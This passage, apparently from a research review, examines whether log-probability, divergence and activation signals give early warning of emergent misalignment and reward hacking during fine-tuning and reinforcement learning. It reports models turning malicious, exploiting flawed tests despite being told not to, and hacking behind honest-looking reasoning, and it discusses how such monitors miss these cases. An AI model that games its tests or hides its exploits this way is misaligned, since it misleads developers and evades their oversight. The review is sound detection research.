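The success rate is an exact function of the log-probability, so the two always change together. The log-probability seems to lead because more of its rise comes early. When the probability of each token reaches 0.80, the log-probability has made more than two thirds of its total rise, but the success rate only about an eighth. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that a curve like the success rate's looks more like a jump when researchers have measured only a few points on it. Widely spaced checkpoints can have the same effect.

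This kind of lead can still be useful while correct answers are too rare to appear in a small sample. A developer who measures the probability the model gives the right answer at several checkpoints can extrapolate the trend to estimate when correct answers will become common, assuming the trend continues.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later disputed that a smooth metric removes every jump. It argues that the probability of the correct option is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions, because it doesn't show whether the model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, has a similar flaw. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always picks the first option with certainty scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.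 The second score is much better, although neither model's answers depend on the question.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that abilities appear once the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not remove this tipping point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the claim that the jumps "evaporate", and points to discontinuities in tasks such as modular arithmetic. The metric probably explains some jumps but not others, so an evaluator has to check each case.

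The objection about multiple-choice questions also applies to measuring misbehaviour. If fine-tuning makes short, blunt answers more likely, the log-probability of a short harmful answer will rise, but so will that of a short harmless one. Comparing the two log-probabilities is more informative than tracking only that of the harmful answer.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence on sudden behavioural change in supervised fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained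 on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

The effect is far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two of the models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them did. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the overlap between medical advice and their test questions about harm and safety.

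Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with a judge model that scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is coherent enough. This threshold can make a steady decline in scores look like a late, sudden rise in misalignment. For example, if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 and their average falls steadily from 80 to 65, 50 and 35, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.04% to 1%, 9% and 37%.

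The scoring rules also differ between studies. The minimum coherence score is 50 in some and 70 in others, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results depend on both the judge and the thresholds. It also notes that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and that a loss of ability can look like misalignment. An onset date, and any lead time measured from it, therefore applies only to the scoring rule used.

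### Gradient and weight signals

If the transition is real, something inside the model might change at or before it. Turner and colleagues (2025) induced emergent misalignment with a very small LoRA adapter of rank 1, which changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. They reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime, and proposed two signals of it, a spike in the gradient norm and a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's vectors. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *An Emergent Mirage* and report their attempt to reproduce it.

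To measure the turn at step $t$, a researcher compares the adapter vector $v_t$ with the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later:

$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. The formula needs the vector from step $t+5$, so an alarm based on it comes at least five steps after the turn. Two-sided windows over checkpoints cause the same kind of delay, whereas the gradient norm is available immediately.

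Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained in three phases, using risky, then safe, then risky answers in some runs and the reverse in others. They used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them, counting an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

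Training on the risky data made the model misaligned, but neither signal consistently accompanied the change. The gradient norm spiked once, near step 200, and Rao and colleagues consider that spike spurious. The direction of the rank-1 adapter also turned sharply near step 200 in the first bad phase, but not in later phases. In every phase, the direction measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so a monitor using it would have had no rule for telling which peak mattered.

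Rao and colleagues say that the turn near step 200 did not match the misalignment scores, but they compare a turn from the rank-1 adapter with scores from the rank-32 adapter. They may have cited the wrong figure. They also used one model and mainly one dataset, so they have shown that the signals are unreliable but have not shown that they never occur.

Response length had a large effect on the behaviour itself. The safe answers in the training data were initially much longer than the risky ones. With that data, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the misaligned model, and a second phase of risky training no longer misaligned it. When Rao and colleagues gave the safe and risky answers similar lengths, the second risky phase misaligned the model again, so the apparent lasting recovery had depended on the difference in length and not only on the advice.

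Rao and colleagues did not measure divergence between output distributions, so their result doesn't show whether divergence rises before misalignment. The adapter's direction is a poor substitute because it can change with little effect on the output, and the output can change a great deal while the direction stays the same. Their finding about length does apply to divergence. A model that learns to give longer answers will diverge from its reference at the tokens where it used to stop, and the extra tokens add to the total. To attribute a divergence to misalignment, an evaluator therefore needs a control run on harmless answers of similar length.

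### Hallucination as a precursor

Rising hallucination might also be an early sign of malicious behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) claim that hallucination rises 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, using a normal, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version of both medical and mathematical data, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination, "evil" (an intent to harm or manipulate) and coherence.

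The log-probabilities in the study come from the judge model, GPT-4.1-mini. Park and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. This makes the scores less coarse, but it doesn't measure how the fine-tuned model's own token probabilities were changing.

The reported lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints does not fit the paper's other numbers. With a checkpoint every two steps, that lead is 36 to 44 steps. Park and colleagues report that hallucination in the medical runs rose from step 2 and that evil began at steps 14 to 16, a gap of 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. By step 20, the evil score had already reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. The lead might be based on another definition of onset, but the peaks are not obviously that far apart either. Park and colleagues place the hallucination peak at checkpoints 10 to 30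 and the evil peak at checkpoints 15 to 40.

Even a lead of six checkpoints would be useful if false alarms were rare. In the mathematical runs, however, hallucination rose above 60 while the evil score stayed below 0.75. An alarm based on hallucination would have been followed by malicious behaviour in the two medical runs with bad data, but not in the two mathematical runs. In the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment*, Park and colleagues acknowledge this difference and recommend the signal for fields where harmful behaviour follows, but a developer would have to know in advance which fields those are. A simpler explanation for the early rise is that bad medical advice consists largely of false claims, so a model trained on it may score high for hallucination as soon as it starts to learn the task.

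Schreiber and Goldstein provide a partial check on other models. They tested checkpoints for misalignment and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Repeating falsehoods is not the same as hallucinating, but it is close enough to ask whether untruthfulness generally comes before misalignment. After training on insecure code, 15 combinations of model and seed deteriorated on at least one measure, but only five deteriorated on both. The table gives the last step before each decline in those five.

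| Model and seed | Last step before misalignment | Last step before loss of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |

Truthfulness declined first in only one of the five cases, and after misalignment in three. These onset times are approximate, because Schreiber and Goldstein define onset as the point where the difference from a model trained on secure code becomes statistically significant. A larger sample would move the measured onset earlier. Still, the order varies too much for a decline in truthfulness to be a general precursor of misalignment.

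### Drift in harmless fine-tuning

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. They recommend stopping training early, which avoided misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. However, task progress does not reliably indicate when misalignment will appear. With medical training, misalignment appeared after an average of only 39% of the progress.

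In a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If this is typical, divergence from the original model would rise well before misalignment and would seem to give early warning of it. But most of the early rise would come from changes in style, which harmless fine-tuning also produces.

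Nghiem and colleagues tested this problem directly, using activations instead of output probabilities. They fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and again on safe answers to the same questions. The dangerous versions gave misaligned answers 7 to 26% of the time, and the safe versions less than 0.5%. Yet for Llama and Qwen, the safe training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did. Two Llama runs also moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The distance a model had moved was therefore not enough to identify misalignment, and their monitor worked better when it used all seven of the directions they measured, such as honesty and harmlessness.

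They also tested training loss, the closest measure to a token-probability monitor in their comparison. It missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of the safe ones. These errors aren't surprising, since loss falls whether a model is learning harmless mathematics or harmful advice. Loss may track misalignment more closely within a single dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Neither study measured output divergence on ordinary prompts, which could behave differently from loss on the training data.

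The most encouraging result for early detection also comes from activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and found one feature they call the "toxic persona". They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. The feature was clearly more active at 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

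This lead is measured in the share of bad data, not in training steps. Each share corresponds to a separate model that had finished training. The model trained on 5% bad answers did not go on to become misaligned, so its alarm would count as false under the rules for testing early warnings. A developer could still use the feature as a reason to inspect the training data, but that is different from predicting when a run will go wrong.

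### Log-probabilities of misaligned answers

A direct test would track the log-probabilities of misaligned answers across checkpoints and compare the timing of any warning signal with the onset of misaligned behaviour. No known study does this for emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, discussed earlier, scored a single harmful reply under several finished models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) come closest in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, but they measured the models only before and after fine-tuning.

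They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each test prompt $x$, they had one misaligned answer $y^m$ and one aligned answer $y^a$. They computed the average log-probability per token of each answer under a model $M$, written $q_M$, and took the difference:

$$S_M=q_M(y^m\mid x)-q_M(y^a\mid x)\qquad\qquad \Delta S=S_M-S_{\text{base}}$$

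Subtracting the aligned answer cancels changes that affect both answers equally, and dividing by length keeps long answers from dominating. As expected, fine-tuning raised $S$ on 50 prompts, by an average of 0.41 to 0.47 nats per token, and $S$ rose on at least 49 of the 50 in every model. On ten further prompts, it rose by an average of about 0.29 nats, with increases on nine of the ten each time.

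The size of the difference was harder to interpret. On nine other prompts, between 39% and 51% of the models' own answers were misaligned. Yet two of the three models gave the aligned answers a slightly higher average log-probability, and the third preferred the misaligned ones by only 0.013 nats per token. A monitor triggered by a positive $S$ would have missed the first two models. Haseeb and Tahir say that the measure doesn't directly estimate how often a model will generate misaligned answers. All the test answers came from the model trained on medical advice, which may have affected the results.

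Extending this measurement to checkpoints would take little computation, since each checkpoint requires only a pass over a few dozen fixed pairs of answers. The threshold should be based on the shifts measured after harmless fine-tuning of the same model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) already applies such a rule to behaviour, counting a shift as misalignment only if it is statistically significant and larger than those harmless training produces.

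The log-probabilities would also have to give an earlier warning than sampling. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test for a divergence monitor because a few hundred sampled answers per checkpoint would usually reveal the behaviour well before it reached the 6% that Nghiem and colleagues count as the onset.

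## Evidence from reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, people choose the answers a model learns from, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces whichever of the model's own answers score well. This allows reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the scoring. A coding model can get a full score for a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, and a model graded by another model can get one by simply stating that its answer is correct. Such answers are usually rare at first, but they can quickly become common because training reinforces each one that scores well. The KL divergence from the starting model is the natural candidate for an early warning.

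### Why divergence rises with reward

A model can't earn more reward without changing how often it gives different answers, so the divergence has to rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the minimum rise. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model over whole responses, and $\Delta$ the rise in average reward. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality gives

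$$t\,\Delta\;\le\;K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big]\;=\;K+\tfrac12t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the limit tightest gives

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Raising the average reward by one standard deviation therefore requires at least 0.5 nats of divergence, and raising it by three requires at least 4.5. The bound holds for any normally distributed score, whether or not the score measures what the developer wants.

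With pass-or-fail rewards, the minimum divergence again depends on how rare passing answers were at the start. If an exploit goes from 0.1% to 90% of answers, the divergence is at least 5.9 nats, but the same minimum applies if the model learns to solve the problems legitimately and its success rate rises by the same amount. The divergence is even less helpful early on. When the exploit has reached 5% of answers and nothing else has changed, the divergence is only 0.15 nats, which could easily go unnoticed alongside the divergence from legitimate learning.

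Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how divergence relates to true success. They needed a cheap stand-in for human judgement, so they treated one reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, and then trained a language model to score well on the proxies. The divergence rose throughout training, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

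$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so a developer who knew both constants could stop training there. But fitting them requires the gold reward, and the peak is sensitive to their ratio. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.5 higher than the developer thinks, the peak comes at 2.7 times the divergence they expected.

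Divergence was a fairly consistent guide within a fixed set-up, where models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same value, but not across methods. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or only about 10 nats for 60,000 draws, and reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same gain. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an alarm set at a fixed divergence would behave much like one set at a fixed step, in both good runs and bad ones.

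Later work has extended the curve without turning it into an alarm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses relevant to any one prompt, the true gain can't exceed

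$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

By this formula, 100,000 comparisons would support at most about 12 nats of useful divergence if every response were relevant, and fewer than 8 if 1% were. Developers cannot measure $p$, the fraction of relevant responses, from a dataset, so the formula is more useful for explaining why a limit exists than for calculating it. The experimental results fit the predicted shape closely, with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99%, but the experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighting instead of a reinforcement-learning run.

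These curves show a gradual loss of quality under a learned reward model. By contrast, an answer either triggers a flaw in a test program or doesn't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can adopt an easy exploit while its KL divergence increases very little.

Limiting divergence with a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. In the 2026 UK AI Security Institute study *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. Each model learned to hack under at least two of the three KL penalties tested, one of which was zero. In a separate sweep with one model, lower penalties made hacking start sooner.

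In one pair of 7-billion-parameter runs, hacking rates were similar with and without a penalty on divergence. With the penalty, the model more often worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning before giving an answer that was a hack. Golechha and colleagues had too few runs to be sure that the penalty caused this difference. If it did, penalizing divergence would make hacking harder to spot by reading the model's reasoning.

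The direction of change may be more informative than its size. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of the weight updates at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run. This comparison doesn't use log-probabilities, and it can't be made until checkpoint 80.

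### Estimating an exploit too rare to sample

If an exploit occurs once in a million answers, direct sampling is hopeless. An evaluator who knows what the exploit looks like can estimate its probability by importance sampling instead, as follows:

1. A second model, the donor, writes the opening of a response, called a prefix. The evaluator chooses a donor whose openings often lead towards the exploit.
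2. The studied model continues from each prefix $y_i$ to a full answer $x_i$.
3. The evaluator checks whether the answer contains the exploit, setting $E(x_i)=1$ if it does and 0 otherwise.
4. The evaluator weights each result by how much more or less likely the studied model was than the donor to write that prefix, and averages over all $m$ attempts:

$$\hat p(\text{exploit})=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p_{\text{studied}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{donor}}(y_i)}\,E(x_i)$$

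Suppose the studied model writes scheming openings 0.001% of the time and exploits the task in 40% of the answers that follow them. The true rate of exploits is then 4 in a million. If the donor writes such openings half the time, 100 attempts yield about 20 exploits. Each exploit has a weight of $0.00001/0.5$, or 0.00002, so the average over the 100 attempts is also about 4 in a million.

The method fails when the studied model has another route to the exploit that the donor rarely takes. Suppose an ordinary-looking opening appears in 1% of the studied model's answers and leads to the exploit 1% of the time. This raises the true rate from 4 to 104 in a million. If the donor writes that opening only once in 100,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly contain no exploit that began this way, and the estimate will stay near 4 in a million, 26 times too low. About one set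 in 10,000 will contain such an exploit, and its weight of 1,000 will raise the estimate to about 100%.

KL divergence determines how many attempts are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number is roughly

$$m\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{proposal})}$$

For a rare exploit, the target is the distribution of the studied model's own answers that contain the exploit, and the proposal is whatever generates the attempts. An evaluator needs about 150 attempts when the divergence is 5 nats, 22,000 when it is 10 nats and 485 million when it is 20 nats. In the example with two routes, the divergence is 15.4 nats, so the evaluator would need about 5 million attempts, whereas direct sampling would have a 95% chance of finding an exploit within 29,000. An evaluator can therefore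 need many more attempts with a badly matched donor than with no donor.

With too few attempts, the estimate usually comes out low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the bound for rare events. If the evaluator makes 1/400 of the attempts the rule requires, the probability that the estimate reaches half the true value is at most 5% plus a term that accounts for how widely the log-weights vary. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that rare, very large weights can make the estimator's average error infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. A small observed spread does not show that the estimate is accurate, since in the example above nearly every set of 1,000 attempts would give about the same wrong answer.

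### EleutherAI's donor model

EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model, using programming problems whose automatic checkers had deliberate flaws. Each problem came with a hint about its flaw. The researchers trained the model on one set of exploits, saving checkpoints along the way, and measured how often it used a different set. They used supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning would have allowed fewer experiments and given less predictable results. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

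To make the donor, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on finished exploits for the test problems, without any reasoning. They then let this copy reason before answering. It still produced a working exploit in about 34% of cases, usually after reasoning that showed the intention to exploit. The first words of that reasoning became the prefixes. Because the fine-tuning did not train the reasoning directly, they expected it to stay close to what the studied model might write.

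Five-word prefixes produced this way had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the studied model, against −28.8 for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −44.5 for those from a fine-tuned Qwen model. They also led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude's. Lengthening the prefixes to 100 words raised the exploit rate to 18.6% but lowered the average log-probability to −145.9.

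The table compares the estimates with the rates found by sampling many answers without a prefix.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate found by direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates of the exploit rate were 60 to 100,000 times too low. Sampling noise can't explain a gap this large, although the measured rate at checkpoint 1 comes from only a few exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the true rate rose by half. Later estimates were up to 3.9 times too high and exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability but possible for a weighted average when a few weights are large. EleutherAI also reports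 ratios between the estimated and true rates, but those for checkpoints 6 and 25 are ten times smaller than its own rates imply.

The early exploits explain much of the failure. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of them followed reasoning that contained no exploit-related words. The model had apparently tried to solve the problem and happened to write code that passed the checker without solving it. The donor's prefixes pointed towards an exploit from the start, so they did not cover exploits that arose by accident. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits followed reasoning without such words, and the estimate was within a factor of six.

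An evaluator with a modest budget would have done better by sampling answers directly. At checkpoint 6, about 1,000 ordinary answers had a 95% chance of containing an exploit. Importance sampling was more useful for four harder kinds of exploit, none of which appeared in direct samples before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, it estimated their rate at 0.08%, close to the true rate of 0.10%. The earlier estimates may also have been informative, but they varied widely and could not be checked against a known rate.

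EleutherAI also tested whether the trend in the estimates could predict which exploits would become common, even if the estimates themselves were wrong. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The rate passed 10% in six of the 16 cases. The table gives the AUC at two early cut-offs.

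| Basis of the prediction | Earlier cut-off | Later cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes from the GPT-OSS donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prefixes from the Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Prefixes written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the cases were independent, a ranking that put all six positives above all ten negatives would happen by chance once in 8,008 tries. The more serious problem is that all six positives came from the model trained on exploits, while eight of the ten negatives came from a control trained on ordinary data. The slope may therefore have separated the models by their training data, which is much easier than predicting how one reinforcement-learning run will turn out. Only two negatives came from the exploit-trained model, which EleutherAI says is too few to support a confident conclusion.

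In the last row, which matters most for anyone hoping to use log-probabilities alone, scoring example exploits directly after the prompt did no better than guessing. This may be because the studied model normally reasons before it answers, so an exploit without preceding reasoning is unusual text for it. The successful donor also had to learn from exploits for the same problems used in the test, which limits the method to flaws the evaluator already knows about. The comparison also omits the alternative that needs the fewest resources, the slope of the exploit rate in ordinary samples.

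### Predicting the onset before training

A rising exploit probability still isn't enough to predict when hacking will take over. As noted earlier, Deng and colleagues found that the starting model's hacking rate alone doesn't determine when this happens, so they built SimHack, a simulator of training. For each training problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It draws simulated answers from these probabilities, then updates them using rules learned from real training runs. Success on one problem can change behaviour on the others.

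They fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter one under eight training recipes, which varied the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of answers per problem. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using the median of five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator's advantage probably comes partly from averaging over 100 simulated runs, since real onsets vary considerably from run to run. The simulator's rank correlation with the true order of the recipes was 0.85, against 0.67 for the real runs.

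The recipe with the lowest learning rate, one of eight, makes both methods look more accurate. Both predicted its onset exactly, most likely because hacking never took over and Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The forecast comes before the first training step, so the lead time is the whole period up to the onset. The forecast was also useful for choosing problem orders. Four orders that the researchers designed and then selected with the simulator had onsets 96.6% later, on average, than four baseline orders. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of processor time, which is less than three runs of the larger model take.

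SimHack starts from measured hacking rates rather than token log-probabilities. The rates come from sampling up to 1,024 answers for each of nearly a thousand problems, about a million answers in all. When none of a problem's sampled answers is a hack, the simulator uses a small positive number as the rate. A good estimate of very low probabilities could make that number more accurate, but nobody has tested whether this would improve the forecast.

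Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about the starting model, provided that it is combined with the flaw it might exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless text, and Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known patterns of it. For each pattern $f$, they multiplied the number of answers per training step, $N=256$, by the share of the starting model's answers that follow the pattern, $\hat p_f$, and by the judge's false-positive rate for it, $\mathrm{FPR}_f$:

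$$\text{exposure}_f=N\,\hat p_f\,\mathrm{FPR}_f$$

A pattern's exposure is the number of times per step that the starting model would be rewarded for it. In one run, one pattern appeared in 2.1% of the model's answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, giving an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.6% of answers, giving an exposure of 1.35. The model exploited the more common pattern first.

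Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of the patterns, and unmodified models didn't start hacking within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models to produce the patterns at different rates, so that common patterns were not always the ones the judge accepted most. Hacking began in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern exploited first, and how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 core runs.

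| Measure | First exploit named (of 12) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Starting model's propensity | 2 | 0.847 |

In these 12 runs, planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the runs started from only three checkpoints. Six further runs are more convincing because they used only 3 to 3.8% planted text, started from separate checkpoints, and tested predictions that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six.

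Exposure also predicted when hacking began. Lyu and colleagues define onset as the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the rate of successful hacks has risen by at least 5 percentage points. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. In the six further runs, the predicted steps were between 59 and 84, and every onset fell inside its 90% window. But the windows were wide, for example steps 44 to 153, and all six onsets came earlier than predicted, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step.

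This result conflicts with SimHack less than it seems to, because Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and compared patterns within a run, whereas Deng and colleagues changed the settings and waited until half of all answers were hacks. Even in the judge study, the starting measurements were not enough to predict hacking, which never began on easy problems, even at exposures as high as 9.4. GRPO rewards an answer relative to others for the same problem, so a successful hack is reinforced more strongly when honest answers usually fail, about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones. Exposure also did not predict what came later, since in several runs a different pattern that the judge accepted more readily overtook the first.

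Lyu and colleagues measured propensity by sampling 4,000 answers, and also tried using log-probabilities instead. The total log-probability of each pattern's fixed text gave an AUC of 0.976, as good as sampling, but the average per token gave only 0.543. An evaluator who wants to know how often a text will appear needs the total, because the average can rank a less likely text higher. Suppose one worthless answer is a single token with a log-probability of −5, and another is a phrase repeated over 20 tokens with a total of −12. The repeated phrase has the better average, at −0.6 per token, because each repetition is easy to predict, but the model is about 1,100 times less likely to write it.

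This is the clearest success for log-probabilities in reinforcement learning so far, but it depends on exploits that consist of a fixed text, whereas a program that exploits its tests can be written in countless ways. Scoring also had little advantage over sampling here, because the first pattern exploited in each run had been common enough to appear at least about 30 times in 4,000 answers. The advantage could be larger in longer runs. If the same relation held far outside the range tested, patterns as rare as those in the unmodified model would take hold after roughly 10,000 steps, and 4,000 samples would probably contain at most one of them.

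### A signal upstream of visible hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for changes in what a model can work out about its own scoring. This ability, which they call PRIME, has three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether a flawed test would accept it, and identifying the flaw that causes any mismatch between the two. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with exploitable tests. At each checkpoint, they tested all three parts by asking the model about a fixed set of solutions, and two judge models scored its replies.

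The three abilities passed a common threshold in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. Their combined score, the share of exploit solutions for which the model did well on all three, passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report that nearby values give the same order.

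The score predicted later hacking even when the current hacking rate was low. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. The score and its components come from judged answers to questions, not from log-probabilities. A parallel set of measurements, based on the network's activations, changed a few steps earlier than the question-based ones. But Beigi and colleagues derived the activation directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common. A developer monitoring a new run would need directions from an earlier run.

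The 40-step lead also depends on setting the onset at 25%. In the study's example, the model submitted an exploit at step 40, which is 84 steps before the score passed its threshold. A developer who read enough of the sampled answers might have found hacks well before then, but the study doesn't compare the score with this kind of reading. The score adds a forecast of whether the hacks will spread. The example also matches what EleutherAI saw in its early checkpoints. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of exploit solutions as correct, and by step 200 this had fallen to 14%. In both studies, the first exploits came before the model showed any clear awareness of exploiting something, so a monitor that checks for deliberate scheming will tend to miss them.

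False alarms are a greater concern. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones in a copy of the model. Hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73, about twice the alarm threshold. The score was just as high in another copy after they blocked all the known exploits. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have kept sounding in both copies. This would have been partly justified, because when they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.
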